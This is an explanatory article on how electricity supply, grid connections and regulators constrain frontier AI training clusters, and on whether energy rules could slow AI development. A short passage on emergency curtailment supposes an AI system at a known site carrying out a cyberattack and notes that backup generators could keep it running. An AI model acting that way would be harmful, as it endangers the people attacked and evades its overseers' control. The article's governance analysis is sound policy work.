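# Energy and grid constraints on frontier AI training

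## How a training cluster gets its electricity

Training a large AI model means running one calculation on many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The networked chips form a training cluster. Companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are known as frontier developers, and their newest clusters draw as much electricity as a city. A developer can build a site and install the chips in under two years, but it can't switch them on until a utility connects the site to the grid or the developer finds another source of power. The grid connection can take longer than the construction. Most of the largest sites are in the United States, so American utilities and regulators matter most.

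Two arguments rest on that mismatch. The first is that electricity is the limiting factor in AI scaling, which means making models more capable by training them with more computation. The second is that the authorities that control grid connections and electricity prices could slow frontier AI without any law about AI. Both arguments depend on how much power the clusters need and on who can delay or refuse it.

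### Megawatts and megawatt-hours

A watt is a unit for the rate at which something uses electricity. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the amount of electricity that a one-megawatt load uses in one hour. Grid connections are sized mainly by the rate. A utility that promises a customer 100 MW needs wires, transformers and power plants that can deliver 100 MW even in the worst hour of the year, however little the customer uses in the other hours.

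The average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research institute Epoch AI. That is a steady 1.2 kilowatts, so one megawatt of constant demand equals the average demand of about 830 homes, and one gigawatt that of about 830,000.

### From chips to a site's load

A training site needs far more power than its chips alone. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that developers used widely for frontier training in 2024 and 2025, is rated at 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 MW. In this example, each server holds eight GPUs alongside ordinary processors, memory and networking gear. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) puts the maximum draw of such a server during training at 8.5 kilowatts, so the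 12,500 servers would draw up to about 106 MW.

Cooling and electrical losses add to the servers' power demand. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. Newkirk and colleagues multiply the maximum server load by the PUE of a nearly worst-case hour and add a 5% margin to get a design load of roughly 131 MW, which the power supply must be able to carry. Average draw is lower because the servers average 7.3 kW each. If the whole site averages 100 MW, a 100-day training run uses 240,000 MWh, about as much as 23,000 American households use in a year.

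Other estimates for the same chips are higher. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, assumes that a whole server draws roughly twice as much power as its chips and that the building adds another 10–30%, which gives 154 to 182 MW for 100,000 H100s. Colossus, the Memphis data center where xAI trained its Grok 3 model on at least that many chips, had a peak capacity of around 150 MW. For servers built on Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to estimate the whole facility's power. Any estimate of power from chip count could easily be off by a fifth.

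### How fast the demand has grown

The cluster that trained GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, drew about 22 MW by EPRI's account. Colossus had about seven times that capacity when it trained Grok 3, released less than two years later. Since 2018 the peak power of the largest training runs has grown about 2.2-fold a year, which is fast but only about half as fast as the computation that goes into them. Two things hold it back: chips do more computation per watt each year, and developers let runs go on for longer, which spreads the same work over more days. EPRI puts this as a simple division:

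growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in run length × growth in efficiency)

With computation growing 4-fold a year, run length 1.26-fold and efficiency 1.4-fold, power grows by 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3-fold.

EPRI and Epoch AI expect longer runs to do less to limit power demand in future. Many frontier runs already last around 100 days, and past 14 or 15 months a run becomes counterproductive, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods can finish at the same time with a better model. The forecast therefore assumes that run length grows by only 10–20% a year. It also assumes that efficiency grows by 33–52% a year and computation by a factor of 4.2. Power demand would then grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year, reaching 1–2 GW for the largest single run by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030.

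The low end of that range is much more plausible than the high end. It roughly continues the historical trend, and Epoch AI notes that it fits the multi-gigawatt sites companies have already announced. The high end assumes that developers who can't lengthen their training runs will build bigger clusters instead, but they might accept slower growth in computation. The forecast also doesn't model in any detail whether anyone could supply the power.

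The sites developers have built since then are also near the lower end. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. In November 2026, the largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) was the one Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2, xAI's second site in the Memphis area, had about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824 MW. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

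These figures cover only computing equipment. Epoch AI's default multiplier of 1.2 for companies like Amazon would bring New Carlisle's total to about 1,240 MW. The figures are estimates based on satellite images, permits and company statements, and Epoch AI expects about one in five to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. New Carlisle's lead over Colossus 2 is well within that error.

The largest planned site on the list, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW of computing equipment in 2028. Even with cooling, it would fall short of 4 GW, so a training run inside the 2030 forecast range would need a site that isn't on the list yet, or several sites working together.

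All of this is a small part of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI calculates that the AI chips sold by the five largest manufacturers through the end of 2025 would draw about 30 GW at full power, close to the peak demand of New York State. Actual draw is lower because not every chip runs at full power. But the count is nearly a year old, and according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. Projections have also risen. In August 2025, EPRI started from 10 GW of AI capacity worldwide, half of it American, and thought the American part could exceed 50 GW by 2030. Eleven months later, Ostrovsky projected 100 GW for American AI data centers by the end of the decade if the trend continues.

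### Training and inference draw on the same sites

Much of this capacity is used for inference, which means running finished models to answer users' requests. OpenAI, the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its computing capacity over time in units of power, reported 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's computation in 2025 went to inference and half to research and development. The final training run of a released model is only a small share of the computation for research and development, and Epoch AI found the same at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Most of the rest goes to experiments and to models that are never released.

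Grid planning relies on load diversity, meaning that millions of refrigerators and motors switch on and off at different moments, so their total demand is smooth. Inference fits that pattern fairly well because it follows the daily habits of many users, but training does not. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) describes tens of thousands of GPUs working in lockstep during training, so that the whole site's demand can jump by tens or hundreds of megawatts in a second when a job starts, saves its progress or fails. Newkirk and colleagues point out that the same load is nearly flat when averaged over an hour.

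A training cluster costs too much to leave idle, so when a run ends, the developer uses the chips for another run, experiments, or inference. EPRI cites the campus that Amazon planned for Anthropic, which was meant to be able to host one massive training run. Amazon may use it for smaller models or inference if runs of that size prove unnecessary. A utility that delays such a site therefore delays all of these uses, and a rule based only on megawatts can't single out training.

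### From request to energization

Procedures vary by utility, but the sequence is much the same. The developer applies to the utility that owns the local wires, stating the site, the megawatts it wants and the date it wants them. The developer usually also supplies a ramp schedule, which shows how demand will climb over the first years. It pays a fee or deposit for a study of the request and often has to show that it controls the land.

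The utility then carries out a load study. Its engineers add the new demand to a computer model of the grid and simulate bad conditions, typically a very hot or very cold day with a major line or power plant out of service. They look for lines that would overheat and voltages that would drop too low. They also have reason to check how a data center would behave during a grid disturbance. In July 2024, a single transmission fault in Northern Virginia caused about 1.5 GW of data center load to drop off the grid within seconds.

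A large load is a customer whose demand is big enough to need its own study. The threshold differs by region; PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, proposes 50 MW. A grid operator runs a region's transmission system and power market, and it reviews the biggest requests or includes them in its own plans. One site matters more in some regions than in others. Bashir and colleagues calculate that a 10 GW campus would equal 6% of PJM's peak demand but 39% of New England's.

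If the grid can't carry the load without upgrades, a facilities study comes next. It lists the work needed, which might include a new substation, larger transformers and several miles of line, with a price and a timetable. The developer and the utility then sign a service agreement that reserves an amount of capacity, sets out who pays for the upgrades, and specifies whether the service is firm (guaranteed except in emergencies) or non-firm (the utility may cut it under stated conditions). The utility usually requires a larger deposit or other collateral at this stage because it is about to buy equipment it may have little use for if the customer withdraws.

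Then the utility builds the upgrades. Newkirk and colleagues report that transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers often have backlogs of several years, and a new line may also need a permit for its route. After construction, the utility tests the meters and protective equipment and energizes the site, which may then start to draw power. Utilities often energize large sites in blocks. The time from request to energization is called the time to power. Newkirk and colleagues write that the wait in the queue alone exceeds five years in some regions, while Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

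The owner of a new power plant follows a different process, applying to the grid operator, or to the utility that owns the transmission lines where there is no grid operator, under procedures that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves. The operator or utility studies whether the grid can carry the plant's output. Under rules FERC adopted in 2023, operators study plants in batches, favor projects that can show they are ready to build, and penalize many of those that drop out late. After the study, the owner signs an interconnection agreement and pays for some or all of the grid upgrades the plant requires.

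Power plants and large loads have usually waited in separate interconnection queues, so approving a cluster does not by itself add the generation it will use. A utility can have the wires ready before the region has enough plants to meet peak demand. Gas turbines could help fill the gap, but their waiting lists are four to seven years long, according to quotes collected by Newkirk and colleagues. Some developers instead put power plants on their own side of the meter.

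### Who decides what

The Federal Power Act of 1935 divides authority over electricity between the federal government and the states. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, in which generators sell to utilities and other resellers. The states have authority over retail sales, local distribution and most decisions about building power plants. A data center is a retail customer, so the state regulates its rates. But a very large one may connect directly to a high-voltage line that FERC regulates. Who governs that connection has been in dispute since October 2025, when the US energy secretary asked FERC to write rules for it.

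| Body | What it decides |
|---|---|
| Utility | When and at what cost it can serve the site; it also builds the local upgrades and proposes the tariff |
| Grid operator | Regional transmission plans, the queue for power plants, the rules of the power market |
| FERC | Whether to approve the grid operator's rules and the rates for interstate transmission |
| State utility commission | Retail tariffs and special contracts; in many states also the routes of new lines |
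| City or county | Zoning, building permits, noise limits |
| State or local air agency | Permits for backup diesel generators and on-site turbines |

At New Carlisle, Indiana Michigan Power is the utility and PJM operates the grid. The Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission approves retail rates, and St. Joseph County controls zoning. Most of Texas, by contrast, has its own grid, operated by ERCOT. That grid lies almost entirely within the state, so the state commission, rather than FERC, has most of the say over rates. In Memphis, a city-owned utility buys its power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation, and the state commission doesn't set the utility's rates.

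These bodies differ in their power to block a project, and none is responsible for judging what the computers are used for. A utility normally has a legal duty to serve customers in its territory, so it mostly influences when a cluster gets power and at what price. A county, however, can refuse to rezone the land.

### What a large customer pays for

A tariff is the approved document that sets the prices and terms of service. It splits a large customer's bill into several parts. The energy charge covers the megawatt-hours used. The demand charge depends on the customer's highest draw, usually averaged over 15 or 30 minutes, and helps pay for wires and equipment large enough to supply it. Transmission charges, smaller surcharges and taxes may appear as separate items.

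In regions with a capacity market, a site also pays a capacity charge, which passes on payments to generators for being available when demand peaks. PJM sets those payments by auction, normally years ahead. The July 2026 auction cleared at its cap of about $325 per megawatt per day, according to the Joyce Foundation's *Fresh Coast Data Centers Bi Weekly Update* (2026). At that price, a site that adds 131 MW to the peak would pay roughly $15.5 million a year.

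The developer may also owe a share of the upgrade costs, separately from the monthly bill. Many utilities now charge a minimum for reserved capacity, whether or not the customer uses it. A developer that reserves 500 MW but installs only enough chips to use 200 MW would then still pay for part of the unused 300 MW.

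## Is electricity what limits scaling? The two answers

People who argue about whether electricity limits AI often mean different things by "limit". In this dispute the useful meaning is the economist's: an input is binding if more of it, with nothing else changed, would raise output. The output here is the computation a developer can run. Chips and power only work together, so the capacity in use is the smaller of two numbers:

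capacity in use = the smaller of (power the developer's chips need, power its sites may draw)

Suppose a developer owns chips that need 300 MW but may draw only 200 MW. More chips of the same kind would add nothing, while another 50 MW would raise its computation by a quarter. If it could draw 400 MW, it would have power to spare, so it would gain computation from more chips but not from more power. The only way to get more computation from a fixed number of megawatts is to replace old chips with more efficient ones.

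The answer also depends on the time span, because the supply of almost any input will grow over ten years if buyers pay enough, but hardly any will within six months. The disagreement is mainly about the next two to five years.

### The case that power binds

On this view, America has enough electricity but too few ways to connect to it. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) points out that much of the grid's capacity goes unused outside a few peak hours. But new data centers and power plants have to wait for studies and upgrades before they can connect, which can take longer than getting the chips and buildings ready.

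Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in a podcast interview in late 2025 that he had chips in inventory that he couldn't plug in. He lacked finished buildings close to a power supply, which isn't quite the same as lacking electricity. Works in Progress quotes Mark Zuckerberg saying that Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang saying that "every data center in the future will be power-limited". The three executives know their own supply chains, but they aren't neutral. A company that wants faster approvals has reason to stress the shortage, and if power is scarce, Nvidia can charge more for its most efficient chips.

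Estimates of the grid's spare capacity are better evidence. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the United States is adding barely 15 GW a year of capacity that planners can count on when demand peaks. Solar farms and batteries add much more on paper, but planners discount them because they may have no power to supply in the worst hours. The paper expects data centers alone to add 21 GW of demand in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030, so it estimates that the spare capacity will be gone by 2027. The grid operator PJM already came out of its 2027–28 auction about 6.5 GW short of its target reserve. The paper also reports that developers commonly see a utility promise, say, 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because transformers or circuit breakers haven't arrived. The utility usually faces little or no penalty.

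The leasing market supports the same conclusion. Data center operators leased a record 18 GW worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 while vacancy almost halved, according to DatacenterHawk figures reported in TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026). One of the consultancy's directors said that smaller cloud companies pay a premium for faster delivery, which they would have little reason to do if they were still waiting for chips.

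The build-out is continuing despite these constraints. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that about 20% of planned data center capacity could be delayed, which would leave most of it on schedule. Developers can also sometimes install their own generation when the grid can't supply enough power. When xAI's Colossus opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the local utility, so xAI brought in 422 MW of gas turbines.

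### The case that chips bind

*US Grid Constraints* comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips and data centers. Dylan Patel, who founded the firm and co-wrote the paper, is also a prominent advocate of the opposite answer. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from early 2026, he argues that power is hard to get but money can buy it, while extra spending takes much longer to increase chip production. Builders can finish a data center in under a year, and Amazon has done it in eight months. A chip factory takes two to three years, and its owner then has to fill it with machines that very few companies can make.

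The scarcest of those machines, he expects, will be the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools that print the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, at about 70 a year now and a little over 100 by 2030. Patel works out how many of them a gigawatt of AI chips requires:

- One gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 of the most advanced wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips. Each wafer goes through an EUV tool about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes.
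- Memory and other components bring the total to about 2 million passes.
- A tool that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time manages about 590,000 passes a year, so a gigawatt of chips a year needs about three and a half tools.

With about 700 EUV tools worldwide by 2030, chipmakers could produce at most 200 GW of AI chips a year. If American data centers add 84 GW in 2030 and keep the 70% share of the world's AI capacity that Patel gives them, the world would add about 120 GW that year. EUV tools would then limit AI chip production only if phones, computers and other products used at least 40% of them. Patel thinks the tools will be the limit by 2028 or 2029, which assumes that AI companies will want more capacity than his own firm expects them to build, or that other industries will keep a large share of the tools.

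Memory is a more immediate problem. Its makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories, and new factories won't produce much until late 2027 or 2028. Patel says the price of ordinary memory has tripled and that about 30% of the roughly $600 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest in 2026 goes to memory. This counts against the idea that power alone limits scaling. A company with chips sitting idle for lack of power has little reason to bid up the price of memory for more chips, unless it is buying well ahead.

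Electricity, by contrast, is a small part of the cost of computing. Patel puts the full cost of running an H100 at $1.40 an hour and says that doubling the price of power would raise it to about $1.50. That fits the earlier example, in which each H100 accounted for about one kilowatt of a site's average load. If power cost ten cents per kilowatt-hour, doubling its price would add ten cents an hour. A developer who can't get the most efficient gas turbines, at about $1,500 per kilowatt, can therefore afford ship engines, fuel cells or converted aircraft engines at more than twice the price.

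Money can also limit scaling. A gigawatt of capacity costs about $50 billion to build, on Patel's figures, or $10–13 billion a year to rent. He recalls that suppliers refused to sign contracts with OpenAI for about four months because they doubted it could pay, then changed their minds once it had raised the funds. Anthropic bought cautiously because it feared bankruptcy if revenue fell short. When revenue jumped, it had to look for capacity at short notice and higher prices. More electricity in general wouldn't have helped either company much, because OpenAI needed credit and Anthropic needed finished capacity.

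Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) measures scarcity more broadly, by estimating how many tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write, the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce if they all ran one large open model. It puts capacity at the end of 2025 at 500 million to 20 billion tokens a second, depending on the length of the requests, and demand at current prices at 200 million to 4 billion. The ranges overlap, but capacity is growing about 3.4-fold a year and demand about 10-fold, so a shortage is likely soon if both trends hold. For long requests, the first limit on output is how fast a chip can move data in and out of its memory.

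That estimate strengthens the case that developers will pay for more capacity, but it doesn't show whether chips or power is the limit, because Epoch AI counted the chips sold as if they were all running. The rising rent for old chips doesn't show this either. Patel has seen AI developers sign contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, but that rent covers a chip that already has power, so a shortage of either would raise it.

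### What a year's delay costs

The strongest argument that money can solve the power problem is based on what a developer loses by waiting. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, estimate that a power plant for one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $5 billion. They write that in the September 2026 market, a gigawatt serving paying customers can bring in $100 billion a year at a gross margin above 90%. The plant would pay for itself in about 20 days, so a developer should accept an expensive and inefficient plant if it can supply power even a few months sooner than the grid.

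These authors also work for SemiAnalysis, which sells the models behind the figures to investors, technology companies and energy firms, and advertises them throughout the article. Outsiders can't check the figures, though they may still be right. The $100 billion is also far above what Patel's own numbers implied half a year earlier, when he estimated that Anthropic would need about 4 GW to earn another $60 billion a year, or $15 billion per gigawatt. The capacity that a developer uses for research and development earns nothing directly.

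So it is worth testing the argument with much lower revenue. The result depends on whether the developer has already committed to the chips. If it has, it pays for them whether they run or not, and every dollar of revenue counts toward the plant. If it hasn't, it should first subtract about $10 billion a year for renting the gigawatt. Leaving out fuel and other running costs, the $5 billion plant pays for itself as follows:

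| Revenue per GW a year | Chips already committed | Chips not yet committed |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 18 days | 20 days |
| $15 billion | 4 months | 1 year |
| $10 billion | 6 months | never |

With revenue ten times lower, the conclusion still holds for a developer whose chips would otherwise stand idle, because six months is much less than the years a grid connection can take. It fails for a project that is still on paper, because $10 billion a year barely covers the gigawatt's rent and leaves no profit to gain by building sooner. Whether a developer goes ahead therefore usually depends more on the revenue it expects than on the price of power.

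The argument's second weakness is that it shows only what one buyer would pay, and paying more doesn't immediately increase the supply of transformers. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that several large manufacturers have sold their main equipment lines three to four years ahead and need two to three years to expand production. Buyers of on-site power equipment now pay 10–15% up front to hold a place in line. Until the factories expand, much of the extra money determines who gets the equipment, and only some of it increases supply. Skilled labor is also limited. OpenAI's Abilene site had about 5,000 workers at its peak, and Patel calls labor a huge constraint in its own right.

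Frontier developers and their cloud partners are among the richest buyers in line for electricity, so a power shortage may hit smaller companies first and leave the largest training clusters almost on schedule. A chip shortage may have the same effect, because frontier developers and their partners can outbid everyone else.

### Did half of the 2026 capacity slip?

If power were holding back many sites, projects should be opening late. In 2026 many news outlets repeated the claim that half of the year's planned American capacity faced delay or cancellation. The claim came from Sightline Climate (2026), a data firm that counted at least 16 GW due to open worldwide that year, in about 140 projects. Only about 5 GW was under construction. Since a large data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, the firm predicted that 30–50% of the capacity would not open by the end of the year.

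Bloomberg then published a story in April based on Sightline's American figures of about 12 GW due and 5 GW under construction. Others retold the prediction as fact. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* (2026), for example, presents a projection by analysts as something that had already happened. But in Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), a Sightline analyst said that openings in 2026 were on track to beat the 2025 record of nearly 6 GW.

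Knuhtsen and colleagues dispute both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction. Using satellite images, they find more than 5 GW under construction at the two largest cloud companies alone. They also argue that much of the "missing" capacity never had a realistic 2026 date. For example, one company announced a 5 GW campus with the first 300 MW due in 2026, but the images show no work on the site. Their forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months for data centers that the big cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for those that other developers build and lease out. That stability is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a forecast that already allows for delays won't change when the delays happen, and because SemiAnalysis is comparing its forecast with its own earlier numbers.

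The investment bank Jefferies found 12 GW under construction out of 24 GW scheduled in the United States for 2026, according to The Register (2026). That share is about the same as Sightline's, but both of Jefferies's figures are at least twice as large, which suggests that Sightline's list was far from complete. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026), also based on satellite images, reports that developers started building 38 GW in the latest 12 months, twice as much as in the 12 months before. They must therefore have started about 19 GW between the autumns of 2024 and 2025, most of which would be due around 2026. This is close to SemiAnalysis's forecast of 21 GW for the year. However, satellite images can't show whether a finished building has power, so the counts are better evidence of construction than of energization.

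Measuring delay makes more sense among projects that someone is likely to build. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) estimates that slow construction pushes nearly a third of the capacity it expects for 2027–28 past its planned year. Sightline found that 26% slipped in 2025. These delays are serious, but power is only one of the causes. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) also lists equipment shortages and local opposition.

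### A forecast from 2024

In 2024 Epoch AI studied what could stop training runs from growing at their usual pace until 2030, and concluded that power would probably be the first limit and chip manufacturing the second. American data center capacity appears to have grown faster than Epoch expected. Epoch put it at about 40 GW and expected growth of about 15% a year, to as much as 90 GW in 2030, which would mean about 55 GW by now. Cleanview counts 65 GW in operation and another 58 GW under construction, so the total will pass 90 GW well before 2030 even if only half of the current construction opens. The two sources don't count exactly the same buildings, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

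The estimate was low mainly because it relied on how much power utilities and analysts then expected data centers to use, and suppliers could deliver more once demand rose. Epoch AI called the figure "arguably conservative" at the time, and noted that a developer willing to pay for new power stations three to five years ahead could get much more power.

Its estimate for single sites has held up better. It described campuses of 1 to 5 GW as likely by 2030 and estimated that a training run on the existing trend would need about 6 GW. New Carlisle has passed 1 GW four years early, but no site on Epoch AI's current list would be big enough for a 6 GW run.

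### Different limits at different times and places

SemiAnalysis can give both answers because one is about the grid and the other about total power supply. The American grid may run out of spare capacity in 2027 without power limiting scaling, as long as developers can build enough power plants of their own.

The limit has also moved from year to year. Patel's interviewer recalled that power had been the bottleneck in 2025, but by early 2026 Patel named chips as the main one. He also said that data center delays were keeping several cloud companies from delivering all the capacity they had promised. Both shortages can exist at once because a company that plans well orders chips to arrive when its sites are ready. It then has few spare chips and little spare site capacity, so more of only one would add little computing power.

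Whether electricity limits scaling can depend more on the location than on the year. Oracle's Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico that is part of OpenAI's Stargate program, was to run on its own gas-fueled plant. The state refused to let the plant's gas pipeline cross its land, FERC opened a full review, and Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate of first power to 2029. More chips would not bring that date forward. But Oracle can install the chips at another site that has power, so its total computation falls by less than the campus's planned capacity, an option that a developer with only one site doesn't have.

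Local power limits affect training more than inference because a training run needs its chips at one site or at a few closely linked ones. A country can therefore have plenty of power spread over hundreds of data centers and still have nowhere to put the largest run.

From 2027 to 2029, whether electricity limits scaling depends largely on the power plants that developers build for themselves. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect these plants to power well over half of new American data centers from 2028. If many of the plants are late, even companies that can afford both chips and power will have chips they cannot yet run. If the plants are on time, memory and EUV tools are more likely to be the limits.

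## Can energy rules slow frontier AI? The case for and the case against

If a lack of electricity can hold back a training cluster, then the authorities that control electricity can hold it back too. But "slowing AI with energy rules" can mean three things:

- Energy rules can slow AI by accident. A utility that makes a campus wait for a transformer, or a commission that raises a minimum charge to protect households, isn't trying to affect AI at all.
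- A government can use energy law to slow AI on purpose, for example with a moratorium (a temporary ban) on new data centers.
- A government can let data centers connect but attach conditions about AI, such as an audit of the models that developers train there.

People often use evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another. For example, a four-year wait for a substation shows that grid delays can be long, but not that a regulator could lawfully impose the same delay because of what a model might do.

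### Why energy looks like a useful control

A gigawatt campus can't be moved, whereas a developer can copy a finished model in hours and smugglers can carry chips across borders. The campus needs land, cooling, a substation and years of paperwork, and it gives off enough heat for satellites to detect. The developer also must apply for most of its permits before training anything there, so a government could act before a dangerous model exists. Masley, a blogger who worries about advanced AI but is skeptical of data center bans, estimates that frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses and considers this lucky for anyone who wants to govern it.

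Supporters also argue that energy controls would fail for different reasons than other controls do. Tests can miss a model's dangerous abilities, and companies can drop their safety promises under competitive pressure. A developer could escape a grid rule by building its own power plant, but that wouldn't help it pass a safety test. An energy rule could therefore add some protection even if some developers found ways around it.

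A government could use energy law in several ways short of a ban, and each has a rough precedent:

| Lever | What the developer would have to do | Nearest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Say who owns the site, who its main customers are and whether it trains frontier models | Cryptocurrency miners in Québec declare themselves when they request a connection |
| Verification | Let an outside auditor check those statements | Utilities often wait for an electrical or fire inspector's approval before energizing a building |
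| Conditional access | Meet safety requirements to get a connection, a faster one or firm service | Singapore awards new data center capacity through a government call for applications |
| Monitoring | Report new chips, customers or types of model after opening | EU data centers above 500 kW report their energy performance every year |
| Emergency curtailment | Cut its power use when an authority orders it | The Texas grid operator had utilities cut off about 10,500 MW of demand in February 2021 |

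Québec offers the closest precedent because its rules depend on what the computers do. The public utility Hydro-Québec has a separate rate for businesses that devote at least 50 kW of equipment to cryptocurrency mining and similar uses. If a customer requests a connection for another purpose and Hydro-Québec finds it mining within five years after the power is turned on, different connection costs apply. The utility can also order miners to cut their demand to 5% of their recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year.

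AI would be harder to single out than cryptocurrency mining. Miners mostly use machines that can only mine, whereas the chips that train a frontier model can also serve users or run scientific simulations. Sudden jumps in a site's power demand might indicate training, but a large battery would hide them. An AI version of the Québec rule would probably need inspectors or access to the operator's records.

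The US is moving toward requiring more disclosure from large electricity users. In October 2026 FERC approved a PJM registry of customers that need 50 MW or more, which will record each site's location, power supply and ramp schedule, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a bill that would make AI data centers above 50 MW report their environmental impact every year. Neither covers which models a site trains, but adding a question to an existing form is easier than setting up a new reporting system.

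Curtailment on the Québec model would barely slow training. A 100-day run lasts 2,400 hours, so it would finish about 12 days late even if all 300 hours of curtailment fell within it. Emergency powers make more sense when authorities suspect that an AI system at a known site is doing harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack. Even then, cutting the grid connection might not stop the computers, because large data centers usually have backup generators, so an order to stop a dangerous system would have to cover the generators too.

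### Could megawatts anchor a treaty?

A ban on large new data centers is easy to explain and fairly easy to check, which is rare among proposals for governing AI. Some supporters therefore think it could be the basis for an agreement between the United States and China. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, compares this with the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow reduced their nuclear arsenals and inspected each other's. Governments could shut down data centers under similar inspection.

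Power is a coarse measure of AI capability, however. If a treaty froze a country's AI power use, developers could still increase its computation by roughly a third to a half each year by replacing old chips, based on EPRI and Epoch AI's forecast of chip efficiency. That is far slower than the growth the two organizations expect in the largest training runs, but the treaty's parties would have to lower the cap every year to stop growth altogether.

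Satellites also cannot show what a data center is computing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to halt work toward AI far more capable than people. Their *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) looks more closely at the hardware, with several ways to locate existing AI chips and monitor them. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) instead proposes giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies.

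Both approaches would reveal more than a power meter but need more cooperation from the country under inspection. Energy data may be most useful as a cross-check. If a government declares chips that need 2 GW but its data centers draw 3 GW, inspectors know to ask about the difference.

### Would the building just move?

The most common objection is that developers will build somewhere else. Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, by Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, contrasts data centers with nuclear weapons, which require rare materials that governments can control. Many countries can supply what a data center needs, apart from advanced chips. When Singapore paused new data centers, construction continued elsewhere in the region. If American projects went abroad, the United States would also lose some of its influence over them.

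Masley makes the same argument about American states. He thinks the big AI companies mostly don't fight local opposition, because other counties compete for the projects. He cites a rough estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by 5 to 10 hours.

A developer that moves to another site, though, usually has to join another utility's queue, which could take years for a gigawatt campus. Masley says he knows of no data center restriction that has affected a frontier training campus. The closest case may be the pipeline dispute that delayed Project Jupiter in New Mexico, although it isn't clear that OpenAI planned to train frontier models there.

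A national moratorium would prevent developers from moving to other states, and export controls on chips could make it harder for them to move abroad. Masley accepts that the two together might be good policy. The moratorium bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in 2026 includes export controls. Asterisk objects that the bill would make chip exports depend on whether other countries adopt comparable rules, including some unrelated to AI safety.

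Other opponents of the bill object because they expect it to slow AI. "Pausing data centers is pausing AI," write Koopman and Frazier in *The problem with pausing data centers*, and they don't want politicians to ration progress. Their view contradicts the claim that moratoria achieve nothing only if both refer to the same kind of moratorium. A county ban mostly moves construction elsewhere, while a national ban with working export controls would probably reduce it.

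A patchwork of local bans could even make AI harder to govern. If developers respond by spreading their chips over many smaller buildings, governments will find it harder to tell where frontier training is happening. Anyone who values energy law mainly for the disclosure it requires therefore has a reason to prefer a few very large, well-documented sites.

### Existing computers and better software

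A ban on new sites leaves existing ones running, and developers can shift their use from inference to research. A developer that splits its computation evenly between the two, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, could increase its research computation by half if it gave up half of its inference, or double it if it stopped serving users. Masley therefore expects a ban to hurt users before it hurts training, making AI slower and more expensive for the public while models keep improving.

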